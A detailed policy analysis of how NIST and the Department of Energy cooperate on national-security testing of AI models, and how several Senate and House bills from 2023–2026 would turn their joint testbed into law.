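| Getting access to companies' models | Leads negotiations for both departments | Relies on Commerce |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | May learn classified results if staff have clearances and need to know | Leads classified and unclassified tests |
| Chemical and biological tests | Leads unclassified tests | Performs classified and unclassified tests |
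| Tests of hacking, autonomy and loss of control | Leads unclassified tests | No specific role |
| Supercomputers and classified cloud testbeds | Requests access | Makes its "best effort" to provide access |
| Foreign governments and outside testers | Puts them in touch with the Department of Energy | Works with them through Commerce |

In principle, a test of a model's nuclear knowledge would start with NIST's AI center asking the developer for access. Weapons experts at the National Laboratories would then question the model, in a classified setting if necessary, and judge how much a bomb maker could learn from its answers. The experts could share their conclusions with NIST staff who had the right clearances. NIST's center, which deals with the developer, could then ask the developer to fix any problem they found.

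This division is sensible, partly because AI companies may prefer to negotiate with one agency instead of several. The roles overlap on chemical and biological weapons, where both departments can run unclassified tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), lists classified tests of these risks as one of the agreement's main areas of work. The memorandum does not assign classified tests of hacking ability to either department, an omission that became more important in 2026.

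The memorandum's commitments are weak. It creates no legally binding obligations and transfers no money between the departments, and each pays its own costs. Either can leave with 30 days' notice. The agreement will expire in August 2029, seven months after the next president takes office, unless the departments renew it.

### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, NIST's center, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The institute chaired it, and the Department of Energy and ten of its 17 laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which announced its membership the following month (PNNL, 2024). The other founding members came from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes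 of Health.

The members planned to work together to develop tests, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming exercises. They could also cover some of what the memorandum left out. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more experience of classified hacking than NIST, was a member from the start.

The taskforce survived the change of administration. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked it to carry out unclassified evaluations and to work with other agencies on methods and tests, according to the House Science Committee (2026). That is close to the role NIST had under the memorandum. By May 2026, the taskforce had grown to include participants from more than 10 agencies. This growth suggests that the administration did not want to end the work, though it does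 not show how much testing the agencies do.

CAISI has also obtained the model access that the taskforce needs. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which replaced or extended earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

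The agreements allow classified testing, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The Department of Energy's weapons experts would be most useful in this arrangement, but NIST has not said how many of the 40 evaluations involved them.

### Few public results

NIST and the Department of Energy do not seem to have published any joint evaluations. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists only the center's own tests and the developer's reported results as sources. CAISI assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The department's experts may still have helped with some evaluations without receiving credit.

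Secrecy probably explains much of this. But the agencies could safely publish the number of models they have tested together and a general account of how they scored them. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the agencies test models regularly or only meet occasionally.

Scale AI has been more open about its work with CAISI on chemical risks. Experts chose the 600 questions in its DualChem benchmark, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a method for making a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one.

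Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The memorandum gives the Department of Energy a role in that subject, but FedScoop's account of the project does not mention the department.

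The two agencies have meanwhile built testbeds separately. In April 2026, the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for companies that run or supply the power grid. A user uploads a model and chooses attacks to run on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose private data, and how well it performs when something fails. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) says the testbed offers "apples-to-apples comparisons" between models but does not mention NIST. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation began three months later.

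Mjölnir covers some of the same properties as the 2025 text, including security and data leaks. If Mjölnir and a NIST testbed count leaks differently, a utility and a federal agency can't compare their results for the same AI assistant. The agencies could agree on a common method without a new law, but they have had the memorandum since 2024 and still seem to be working separately on this.

### How the arrangements changed in 2026

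The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 influenced both agencies, though mostly in their separate work. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with developers partly to reflect the plan, and the Department of Energy cited it when launching Mjölnir.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the Treasury Department, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge and requires them to consult NIST. The order does not name the Department of Energy, although it allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

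The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Stanciuc reported that a White House official said the administration had met its August deadline for the framework, but the details are not public. NIST or the Department of Energy may have an unannounced role in it.

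The order gives NIST a consulting role but does not name the Department of Energy. Three days later, the president signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the Secretary of Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. These directives do not end the two agencies' cooperation, but neither seems to treat them as natural partners.

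That same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the June 2 order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the *Wall Street Journal*, which relied on unnamed sources. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

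CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was either short or incomplete. The episode still shows that the center is vulnerable, because a few officials could apparently stop its public reports without changing a law or issuing a public order.

On August 4, NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The centers' names suggest that this work is more about using AI in industry than evaluating models, though anyone who puts AI into a power plant or a factory will need to test it.

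The agreements of September 29, 2026 changed less for this partnership. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments, and an executive order of the same day directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Apparently as a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in 16 months.

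### What "codify" would mean

A statute could create a legal duty for this partnership, guarantee access to the Department of Energy's resources, require reports to Congress and protect the work from a change of president. The 2025 text does each of these in part.

| | Present practice | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None; either department can leave the memorandum with 30 days' notice | NIST must run the pilot in coordination with the Department of Energy |
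| Access to the department's staff and computers | The department's "best effort" within existing processes | A new memorandum must ensure access, as determined by the Secretary of Energy |
| Reports to Congress | The memorandum requires none | One report, after the first demonstration and standards |
| Survival across administrations | Memorandum expires in August 2029; officials can end the taskforce at any time | No end date, but the duty covers only the pilot |

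The Act's clearest addition would be a legal duty to run the pilot. If NIST dropped the pilot, members of Congress could accuse the agency of breaking the law, whereas now they can only complain that it has changed its plans. But the duty would not cover the work the agencies are known to do together. The Secretary of Energy could withdraw the weapons experts from the taskforce without violating the 2025 text, as long as the pilot on agencies' AI continued.

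The departments would also have to revise their memorandum. The bill requires the two Cabinet secretaries to enter into the agreement, but lower-ranking officials signed the current one. The bill would also give other federal agencies access to the Department of Energy's resources, while in the current memorandum the department promises that access only to Commerce. The secretaries could probably make these changes by amending the existing document.

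The Act would guarantee NIST access, but the Secretary of Energy would determine how much access was necessary, so a reluctant department could still give NIST very little.

The present memorandum is better than the bill's minimum terms in some ways. It covers classified testbeds, and in return the Department of Energy benefits from Commerce negotiating access to models on behalf of both. It also names a coordinator on each side to handle problems, and the two intend to meet at least once a year. A new memorandum could keep these terms, but the bill's 2025 text would not require it to.

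Congress would learn more under the bill than under the current memorandum, which provides only for publicity through joint press releases and a website. The departments intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing it but took about ten weeks. The 2025 text requires a public strategy and a report to Congress, both about standards for agencies' AI. Neither would have to include how often the two agencies test models for dangerous knowledge or what they find.

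### Whether a statute would protect the work

There is a good argument that the agencies don't need the Act. They wrote their memorandum under existing law. The taskforce has outlasted both the president who started it and the executive order behind the memorandum, and it grew to more than 10 agencies without congressional approval. Executive arrangements can adapt quickly, which is useful when new models appear every few months. The bill also would not provide any money, and a lack of money or staff could limit joint testing as much as a lack of legal authority.

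The opposing argument is that all of this depends on officials who can change their minds. President Trump revoked Biden's order almost as soon as he took office, and in June 2026 he gave classified tests of hacking ability to other agencies with a single signature. The memorandum could end in a month, and the taskforce could stop meeting. Senator Budd, a member of the majority party, could only ask the White House to let CAISI publish its work, because no law required publication.

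The second argument is right that these arrangements are fragile, but it supports a different bill better than the 2025 text, which would not have prevented any of the changes in June. Under that text, the president could still have put the NSA in charge of classified cyber tests, and officials could still have told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of frontier models, since those reviews are not part of the pilot.

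The 2023 text would have protected more of the agencies' actual collaboration because it provided for a classified testbed and yearly assessments of misuse. If Congress wants to codify what the agencies do now, it could require them to keep testing advanced models for weapons risks and to tell the relevant committees each year, in secret if necessary, how many models they tested together. That would take only a few lines and would let Congress notice if the testing stopped.

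## How the joint testbed entered the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024

Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a larger AI bill while the TEST AI Act was pending there. She introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 4178, on April 18, 2024, with the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper. The bill was mainly meant to give NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, a basis in law. It also covered public datasets, prize competitions and work with allied countries on standards, and Section 102 contained its own testbed program.

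The April bill would have had NIST lead the testbed program. The version that the committee approved on July 31 would have had NIST and the Department of Energy lead it together for seven years, as would the 2024 text of the TEST AI Act. Drafters seem to have borrowed from each bill for the other rather than simply folding the TEST AI Act into the larger bill, which left out the smaller bill's guarantee of access to the National Laboratories.

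### What would count as borrowing

Two bills could both propose testing AI with the National Laboratories' help without one borrowing from the other, since any senator looking for supercomputers and weapons experts would probably think of the laboratories. It is better evidence of borrowing if both bills give the same agencies the same powers under the same limits. Matching wording is stronger evidence still, unless both bills copied it from an earlier document.

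President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is one such document. It gave both agencies instructions on testbeds, and Encode described the TEST AI Act as a way to carry out the order's broad directives on red-teaming. We therefore have to check whether the order explains a part of S. 4178 equally well before crediting that part to Luján's bill.

### The April bill and the executive order

Section 102 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), as introduced, is titled "Program on artificial intelligence testbeds". The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also NIST's director, would run the program in coordination with the Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) describes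 the same arrangement.

The executive order had named the same three agencies in the same roles. Some of section 102's wording also comes from the order, including "energy-security threats or hazards" and a reference to AI models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The 2023 text of the TEST AI Act has neither phrase and does not mention the NSF.

Under both the April bill and the 2023 text, NIST would lead and the Department of Energy would coordinate with it. Both bills also provide for classified testbeds and mention dangerous weapons. Cantwell's staff must have known about Luján's bill, which had been before her committee for almost six months. The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), from Senator Luján's office, had described NIST and the department as developing testbeds together, although the bill itself put NIST in charge. But the April bill lacks the most distinctive parts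 of Luján's bill, the memorandum of understanding and the right of access to the laboratories. It therefore shares only the general idea, and the executive order is a more likely source of its details.

### The July version

Cantwell and Young then wrote a replacement for the whole bill, as Luján and Thune did for the TEST AI Act. By July 31, when the committee considered both replacements, the two bills had changed in the same way.

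| Version | Who would lead the testbeds | Latest start after enactment | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act, October 2023 | NIST, coordinating with the Department of Energy | None set | None |
| S. 4178, April 2024 | NIST, coordinating with the department and the NSF | 180 days | None |
| TEST AI Act, July 2024 | NIST and the department, jointly | One year | Seven years after enactment |
| S. 4178, July 2024 | NIST and the department, jointly, coordinating with the NSF | One year | Seven years after enactment |

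The new heading of section 102 is the best evidence that Cantwell and Young's drafters had Luján's bill in front of them. Luján's 2023 text calls the corresponding section "Interagency coordination to facilitate testbeds". The replacement for S. 4178 that the U.S. Senate printed for the committee calls section 102 "Interagency coordination and program to facilitate artificial intelligence testbeds". The new heading is Luján's with "program" and "artificial intelligence" added from Cantwell's old one. The executive order does not explain this wording.

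The TEST AI Act lost that heading at about the same time, because Luján and Thune's replacement has a new heading about a pilot program. But a heading has no practical effect and is little evidence of where the section's contents came from.

The shared mechanism is more important but harder to trace. The two replacements match so closely on the move to joint leadership, the one-year deadline and the seven-year limit that coincidence is unlikely. But neither shows when its drafters wrote these terms, so either bill could have had them first. Joint leadership might also have come from the April version of S. 4178, where section 103 already had the two departments "jointly establish" a testbed for discovering new materials. Cantwell and Young could have extended that arrangement to testing AI.

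A third possibility is that the same people worked on both bills. Lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn senators' proposals into legal language, and the office's initials appear on Cantwell and Young's replacement. Committee staff would also have seen both texts before the vote. Either group could have made the two bills more alike without any senator asking.

### What the TEST AI Act took from the larger bill

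Some provisions appeared first in S. 4178, Cantwell's April bill. It defines red-teaming and blue-teaming, which the 2023 text of the TEST AI Act does not mention. Luján and Thune's replacement for that text defined both about three months later.

The April definition of blue-teaming refers to "network vulnerability evaluations" and an AI system's "network security posture", which is close to the cybersecurity definition in NIST's glossary. The July texts of both bills keep this definition but drop the word "network" from both phrases. The April definition of red-teaming also lists what testers might find, such as harmful outputs and unexpected behavior. Both July texts end the definition before that list, so the two bills' definitions are identical.

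Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have made exactly the same cuts independently. The simplest explanation is that S. 4178 adapted language from NIST and the executive order, and the TEST AI Act then took the shortened definitions from a draft of the new S. 4178.

The TEST AI Act's plan for evaluation may also have come from the larger bill. The April version of S. 4178 required the agencies to develop metrics "to assess the effectiveness of the program" and to evaluate it within three years of its start. The 2023 text of the TEST AI Act has neither requirement, but the 2024 text has both, in wording very similar to that of S. 4178. This similarity is weaker evidence than the definitions, because Congress often asks for metrics and a report when it sets up a pilot.

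The drafters did not make the two bills fully consistent. S. 4178 still defines a testbed as "transparent", following the executive order, while the 2024 text of the TEST AI Act omits the word.

### The sponsors' accounts

Senators who supported both bills could have carried provisions from one to the other. Blackburn was an original sponsor of both. Luján did not help introduce S. 4178, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, issued on the day of the vote, names him as one of the bill's leaders. He had good reason to want a joint testbed in S. 4178, because the committee's chair was promoting that bill and it had a much better chance of reaching the Senate floor than his own.

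None of the sponsors seems to have described S. 4178 as containing the TEST AI Act. In the announcement, Cantwell said the bill would create "joint testbeds with our national laboratories" to assess the most complex models. She credited the bill as a whole to recommendations from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, and did not mention Luján's bill. Blackburn praised Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her home state, in connection with new materials, not AI testing. The committee's summary of the April bill does not mention the TEST AI Act.

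The committee also approved both bills on the same day. If Cantwell and Young had meant to absorb the TEST AI Act, the committee would have had little need to send it to the Senate separately. But committees sometimes advance overlapping bills to keep their options open, so this is not conclusive. The July version of S. 4178 probably took a heading from the TEST AI Act, and the TEST AI Act probably took its definitions of red-teaming and blue-teaming from S. 4178. The two bills also shared part of a mechanism, but either bill could have had it first.

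### How the section 102 program would work

The program would bring together NIST, the National Laboratories, other federal laboratories and companies of all sizes to test AI systems and support research on them. The NSF would take part because it runs the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computing and data. The results would help develop standards and encourage what the bill calls a "third-party ecosystem", which presumably means independent organizations that test AI. Cantwell and Young nevertheless removed outside evaluators from the April version's list of groups that the agencies had to consult.

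In this section of the Future of AI Innovation Act, "Director" means the head of the NSF, while in the TEST AI Act it means the head of NIST. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, points out that this leaves some doubt about which director must set up the AI Safety Institute under section 101. The doubt is slight, because section 101 would add its text to the NIST Act, where "the Director" already means the head of NIST.

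NIST and the Department of Energy would have to develop tests that are automated and reproducible, as far as practicable. They would also have to work out how much computing each test needs and look for ways to reduce it. Where practicable, they would develop tests for high, medium and low levels of computing.

The bill does not define the levels, but an example shows their purpose. Agencies might want to know how well an AI agent can break into computer networks. The low version of the test might give the agent 20 short exercises that a small company could run on one rented machine. The medium version might give it several attempts at a few hundred exercises. The high version might have hundreds of copies of the agent attack a realistic model of a company's network for a week, which could require a laboratory's supercomputer. If scores on the low version predicted scores on the high one,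 testers could use the low version to decide which models need the high one.

Developing all three would also show where low-cost tests give misleading results. An agent that fails a short exercise on its first attempt may succeed on its fiftieth, so such a test could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Which dangers come first

The program would prioritize security. The agencies would focus on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own; weaknesses in AI software; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and dangers to critical infrastructure and energy security. Either agency could add other subjects. The agencies would also have to consider whether their tests work for models trained on genetic and other biological sequences, which could help someone create a pandemic.

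Cantwell and Young changed the purpose of this work much as Luján and Thune changed theirs. The April version required NIST to look for ways of deploying an AI system that would create security risks, while the July version required the agencies to identify "security vulnerabilities" of AI systems. As in the TEST AI Act, "vulnerabilities" is a poor fit for a model that gives a terrorist useful advice. But the Future of AI Innovation Act follows the term with a list of dangers that includes offensive hacking and refers to "other capabilities", so a tester could confidently include what a model can do as well as how it might fail.

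The agencies could use classified testbeds at the National Laboratories "if necessary". The July version clumsily calls for the "establishment of and utilization of existing" classified testbeds, which read literally means establishing testbeds that already exist. The April version had more clearly allowed NIST to set up new testbeds or use existing ones, and the July version was probably meant to do the same.

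A separate provision of S. 4178 would have let the agencies use a program that already existed when the bill became law. They created one while the bill was pending, when they signed their memorandum in August 2024 and formed the TRAINS taskforce in November. If Congress had passed the bill that December, the agencies could have built the new program on the taskforce, giving at least part of its work a legal basis until December 2031. Nothing in the 2025 text of the TEST AI Act comes as close to "codifying" their collaboration.

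### How Congress would judge the program

The agencies would have to measure how well the program encouraged partnerships and how it affected the "integration and use" of AI in government and business. These are strange measures for a testing program, because it could succeed and still reduce the use of AI, for example if testers found that a popular model leaked medical records and hospitals stopped using it. The bill does not require the agencies to measure how many serious flaws they found or whether developers fixed them.

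These measures were already in the April version, so they were not a late concession to the bill's critics. They fit how many senators talked about AI at the time. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a law firm's account of the July session, notes that American leadership amid competition from countries such as China was a recurring theme.

S. 4178 would require a single evaluation for Congress, within three years of the program's start. The TEST AI Act's 2024 text would require annual evaluations after the first. S. 4178 also requires an earlier progress report describing the agreements under which NIST pays for the laboratories' help. But the report is due one year after enactment, which is also the deadline for starting the program, so if the agencies took the full year, there might be no agreements to describe.

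### Voluntary tests and confidential models

Companies could also bring their own products for testing. The voluntary program would be open to developers of foundation models, which are general models that can be adapted to many tasks, and to companies that use these models to build AI agents or robots. Under another clause, nothing in section 102 requires anyone to disclose trade secrets or other information.

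The April version described this testing in much more detail. NIST was to study the models' accuracy, bias and unexpected behavior, and could publish reports for a general audience. Cantwell and Young cut these provisions and kept only the offer of a test. They added a clause that lets the agencies release "aggregated, deidentified information", such as an average score for several unnamed models. Withholding the names protects companies that might otherwise decline testing, but it would not help a customer who wants to know which model is safer.

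The committee's own additions could have restricted tests for bias further. Section 304, which was not in the replacement that Cantwell and Young filed, would have required the president to prohibit federal policies that encourage any of a long list of ideas, including that developers should check an AI system for unequal effects on different groups before releasing it. NIST might still have measured such effects for research, but it could hardly have recommended that developers measure them.

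The most serious problem is in the confidentiality rule. If a company marks the material it provides as confidential, only that company and "the Institute" may access it, and section 102 defines the Institute as NIST. The Department of Energy would help run the program but could not see this material.

Suppose a developer gives NIST an unreleased model without its usual refusals and marks both the model and its answers as confidential. NIST wants a physicist at Los Alamos to judge whether the answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The physicist works for the laboratory's contractor, not NIST, so read literally, the rule would stop NIST from showing the answers to the person best qualified to judge them. NIST could share an average score, but the physicist would need to read the answers to make that judgment.

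The developer could avoid the problem by not marking the model as confidential, though few companies would do that with an unreleased product. The drafters probably did not intend this result. They seem to have reused an almost identical rule from Section 101, which applies to the AI Safety Institute, without adding the Department of Energy. The rule makes more sense for the institute, which could do that work alone. NIST's actual agreements with developers do allow evaluators from other agencies to take part.

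### Who would pay the laboratories

Under section 104 of S. 4178, the Department of Energy and its laboratories would provide computers, testbeds and experts to NIST, the NSF or "any other applicable entities" only "on a reimbursable basis", meaning that recipients would have to cover the cost under a written agreement. "Any other applicable entities" could include companies, so a start-up might also have to pay for help testing its model. The TEST AI Act does not specify whether NIST would have to pay for the laboratories' help.

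In this example, which uses invented prices, NIST wants to test how much a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A laboratory charges $2 an hour for each AI processor. At each level of computing, four chemists with security clearances spend three weeks judging the model's answers. Their 480 hours of work cost $72,000 at $150 an hour.

| Level of the test | Processor hours | Computing | Experts | Total |
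|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | $200 | $72,000 | $72,200 |
| Medium | 5,000 | $10,000 | $72,000 | $82,000 |
| High | 200,000 | $400,000 | $72,000 | $472,000 |

If NIST had $1 million a year for these tests, it could pay for two at the high level or 12 at the medium level. Dropping to the low level would allow only one more, because chemists' time accounts for almost all of the cost of a medium-level test. The bill's emphasis on saving computing would therefore help most with tests that software can score. For weapons tests, NIST would save more by using fewer expert hours.

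Payment gives the laboratories a reason to cooperate. A laboratory that lends its chemists loses three weeks of their work, and $72,000 would let it pay other people to do some of it. The National Laboratories already do paid work for other agencies, so the arrangement would be familiar. But section 102 authorizes no money for NIST to pay with. Without a separate appropriation, NIST would have to take the $472,000 from its other programs.

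Joint leadership also makes it unclear under the bill when payment would be due. The rule applies to resources the department provides to others. If a laboratory ran the chemical test as the department's own contribution to the program, NIST could argue that it owed nothing because it had received nothing. The department would probably reply that NIST had asked for the test.

### The waiver and the protections for the Department of Energy

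"The Secretary" may waive the payment rule when doing so is "necessary or appropriate to carry out the missions of the Department of Commerce". Section 104 does not define the term. Section 102 defines it as the Secretary of Energy, but only for that section.

The reference to Commerce's missions suggests that Congress meant the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. In that case, the department that owed the $472,000 could excuse itself from paying. The Secretary of Energy would be a more natural choice to waive a payment owed to the Energy Department, but an odd one to judge what Commerce needs. Congress could have added two words to specify which Secretary it meant.

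A savings clause, which protects existing rights from a new law, limits what a waiver could do. It states that nothing in this part of the bill allows Commerce or the NSF "to use monetary resources" of the Department of Energy or a National Laboratory. NIST therefore could not tell a laboratory to spend $50,000 of its research budget on a new server for the chemical test. With a waiver, NIST might still be able to use an existing server for free, because "monetary resources" most naturally means the department's funds. The department could object that free use also costs it money, since it pays for the electricity and the staff.

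The same clause leaves the department's own AI research program unchanged. Another provision requires the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the testbeds do not duplicate the work of the department's research organizations or of "relevant industries". But an independent test often has to repeat what a developer has already done. If a company reports that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, the government can check that figure only by making similar requests. The program would be of little use as a check on developers unless officials interpreted the rule loosely.

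The April bill had none of these protections. Cantwell and Young added them when they made the Department of Energy an equal partner, and nearly all of them favor the department. The sponsors may have needed them to win the department's cooperation, or the support of senators who oversee the laboratories. They have not confirmed this publicly.

### What the larger bill kept, changed and lost

The table compares the July version of S. 4178 with the 2024 text of the TEST AI Act. "Kept" means only that both texts contain the provision, since it is uncertain which was written first.

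| Feature | TEST AI Act, 2024 text | S. 4178, section 102 and related sections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | NIST and the Department of Energy, jointly | The same, with the NSF coordinating | Kept |
| Duration | Ends seven years after enactment | The same | Kept |
| Classified testbeds | As necessary | If necessary | Kept |
| AI systems covered | Mainly those that federal agencies use or are considering | Any, including models that companies volunteer | Changed |
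| Dangers | Vulnerabilities that threaten critical infrastructure or national security | A list that includes hacking ability and weapons threats | Changed |
| Access to the laboratories | A memorandum must ensure the access NIST needs | The agencies "may use" the laboratories, and NIST pays | Changed |
| Evaluation for Congress | Every year after the first | Once | Changed |
| Red-teaming and blue-teaming | Central purposes of the pilot | Tasks for NIST's AI Safety Institute, not the testbed program | Lost from the program |
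| Narrow definition of national security | Included | Absent | Lost |
| Screening of foreign visitors | A detailed system | A general rule on research security | Lost |
| Repeal of NIST's existing testbed provision | Included | Absent | Lost |

The larger bill, S. 4178, would have been better at finding dangerous capabilities. NIST could have tested a frontier model before any federal agency considered buying it, and the bill's list of priorities includes the weapons risks that the U.S. Senate had reduced to a single example in the TEST AI Act's 2024 text. In this respect, S. 4178 is closer to Luján's original bill than his own replacement is. Leaving out the repeal of NIST's existing testbed provision was also an improvement.

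The TEST AI Act was stronger on access because its memorandum had to ensure that NIST could use the department's people and facilities, whereas S. 4178 only allows the agencies to use them. The April version of S. 4178 had said NIST "shall" use these resources, so Cantwell and Young weakened this provision as they strengthened the department's role. A program with the TEST AI Act's guarantee of access, S. 4178's list of dangers and a budget to pay the laboratories would have been better than either bill's.

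If Congress had passed both bills unchanged, NIST and the Department of Energy would have had to run two joint programs for seven years, one mainly for agencies' AI and one for anyone's. NIST would have been entitled to the laboratories' help in the first program but required to pay for it in the second. Neither bill explains how the two programs would be coordinated, which is another sign that the sponsors had not planned the bills together.

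### Approval in committee and no floor vote

The Senate Commerce Committee says it approved S. 4178 in a separate voice vote and the TEST AI Act in a block with other bills. In *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), Axios expected the Senate to be able to take up the approved bills when it returned in September.

The committee's reported version of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) is dated December 18, a day after the TEST AI Act. Its Section 102 is the same as in Cantwell and Young's replacement. Both bills lapsed without a floor vote when the Congress ended 16 days later. Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

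## Which 2026 bills carry the joint testbed

Two measures from 2026 include a testbed program that NIST and the Department of Energy would run together: the reintroduced Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House. Both are still in the early stages. A House bill on NIST's AI center has gone further, winning a unanimous committee vote in June, but it contains no testbed program.

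### S. 3952 and its hackathon

Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, on February 26, 2026, with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The same four senators introduced the 2024 bill, which Cantwell led. Section 102 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the joint leadership, the one-year deadline, the seven-year limit and the list of dangers from the July 2024 version. It also keeps that version's flaws. The Energy Department's weapons experts would be unable to see material that a company marks as confidential, and the bill doesn't specify which Secretary may waive NIST's payments to the laboratories.

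Section 102 adds one activity, a hackathon, which is a short event where people work intensively on a technical problem, often in competition. The agencies would have to organize at least one during the program's seven years to test the security of AI systems. The bill does not require them to offer prizes or publish the results.

Even so, the hackathon would bring back into the joint program some of the red-teaming that the 2024 bill had left to NIST's AI center. If 50 teams spent a weekend trying to make an AI agent reveal a password from an invented company's files, software could score each attempt, and NIST could use the successful attacks to test later models. The format is much less suitable for weapons risks, because most participants would lack security clearances and the event could spread the answers that the agencies want to contain. The confidentiality rule would also keep participants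 away from any model that its developer had marked as confidential, so they would mostly have to attack models that are already public.

Outside section 102, the sponsors dropped the committee's 2024 provision against encouraging developers to check AI for unequal effects on different groups, so NIST would have more freedom to recommend such checks.

The clause that lets the agencies use an existing program would also matter more now. In early 2024 they had little to use, but they now have the TRAINS taskforce, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation and the Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed for the power grid. They could meet the one-year deadline by linking these under one name. That would save time and money, but it could also let them relabel existing work without jointly testing any more models. Congress might not notice, because the bill's measures of success do not count tests.

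Mjölnir also complicates the bill's rule against duplicating the laboratories' work, because NIST could treat Mjölnir as a reason to leave power-grid AI entirely to Lawrence Livermore.

### Section 401 of the House draft

The joint testbed is in section 401 of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft. The 269-page draft is meant to gather comments before they introduce a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Most of the attention went to its plan to override some state AI laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

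Section 401 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows section 102 of S. 3952, with several changes. It repeats the hackathon clause word for word, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the 2026 Senate bill rather than the 2024 one.

| Provision | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint leaders, in the order named | Head of NIST, Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Energy, head of NIST |
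| Who may see confidential material | The company and NIST | The company and "the personnel of the Program" |
| Who may waive payment to the laboratories | "The Secretary", undefined | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Definition of a testbed | Included | None in the testbed section or the general definitions |
| Statement that nobody has to disclose trade secrets | Included | Absent |
| Use of the program to discover new materials | Included | Absent |

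Naming the Secretary of Energy first probably has no legal effect, because the two officials would still establish the program "jointly". The drafters may have chosen that order only because a Cabinet secretary outranks an under secretary. If the officials disagreed about what to test first, neither bill would give one of them the final decision.

The change to the confidentiality rule matters much more. If a developer gave the program an unreleased model, NIST could now show the model's answers to a weapons physicist at Los Alamos, as long as the physicist was working on the program. "Personnel" is a better word here than "employees" would be, since most laboratory staff work for contractors.

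But the draft does not define the program's personnel. The program would bring in companies and universities as partners, so an engineer on loan from a rival developer might count as personnel. A company would want that settled in writing before handing over a model worth billions of dollars. Congress could allow access only to federal and laboratory staff who need the material for a particular test.

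The draft also makes the waiver clearer, though not necessarily fairer. In the previous section's example, NIST owed a laboratory $472,000 for a large chemical weapons test. Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce could cancel that debt after finding it "necessary or appropriate" to do so for one of the Commerce Department's missions. The Secretary of Energy, whose department had done the work, would have no say. Commerce could apparently also excuse a start-up from paying for a laboratory's help.

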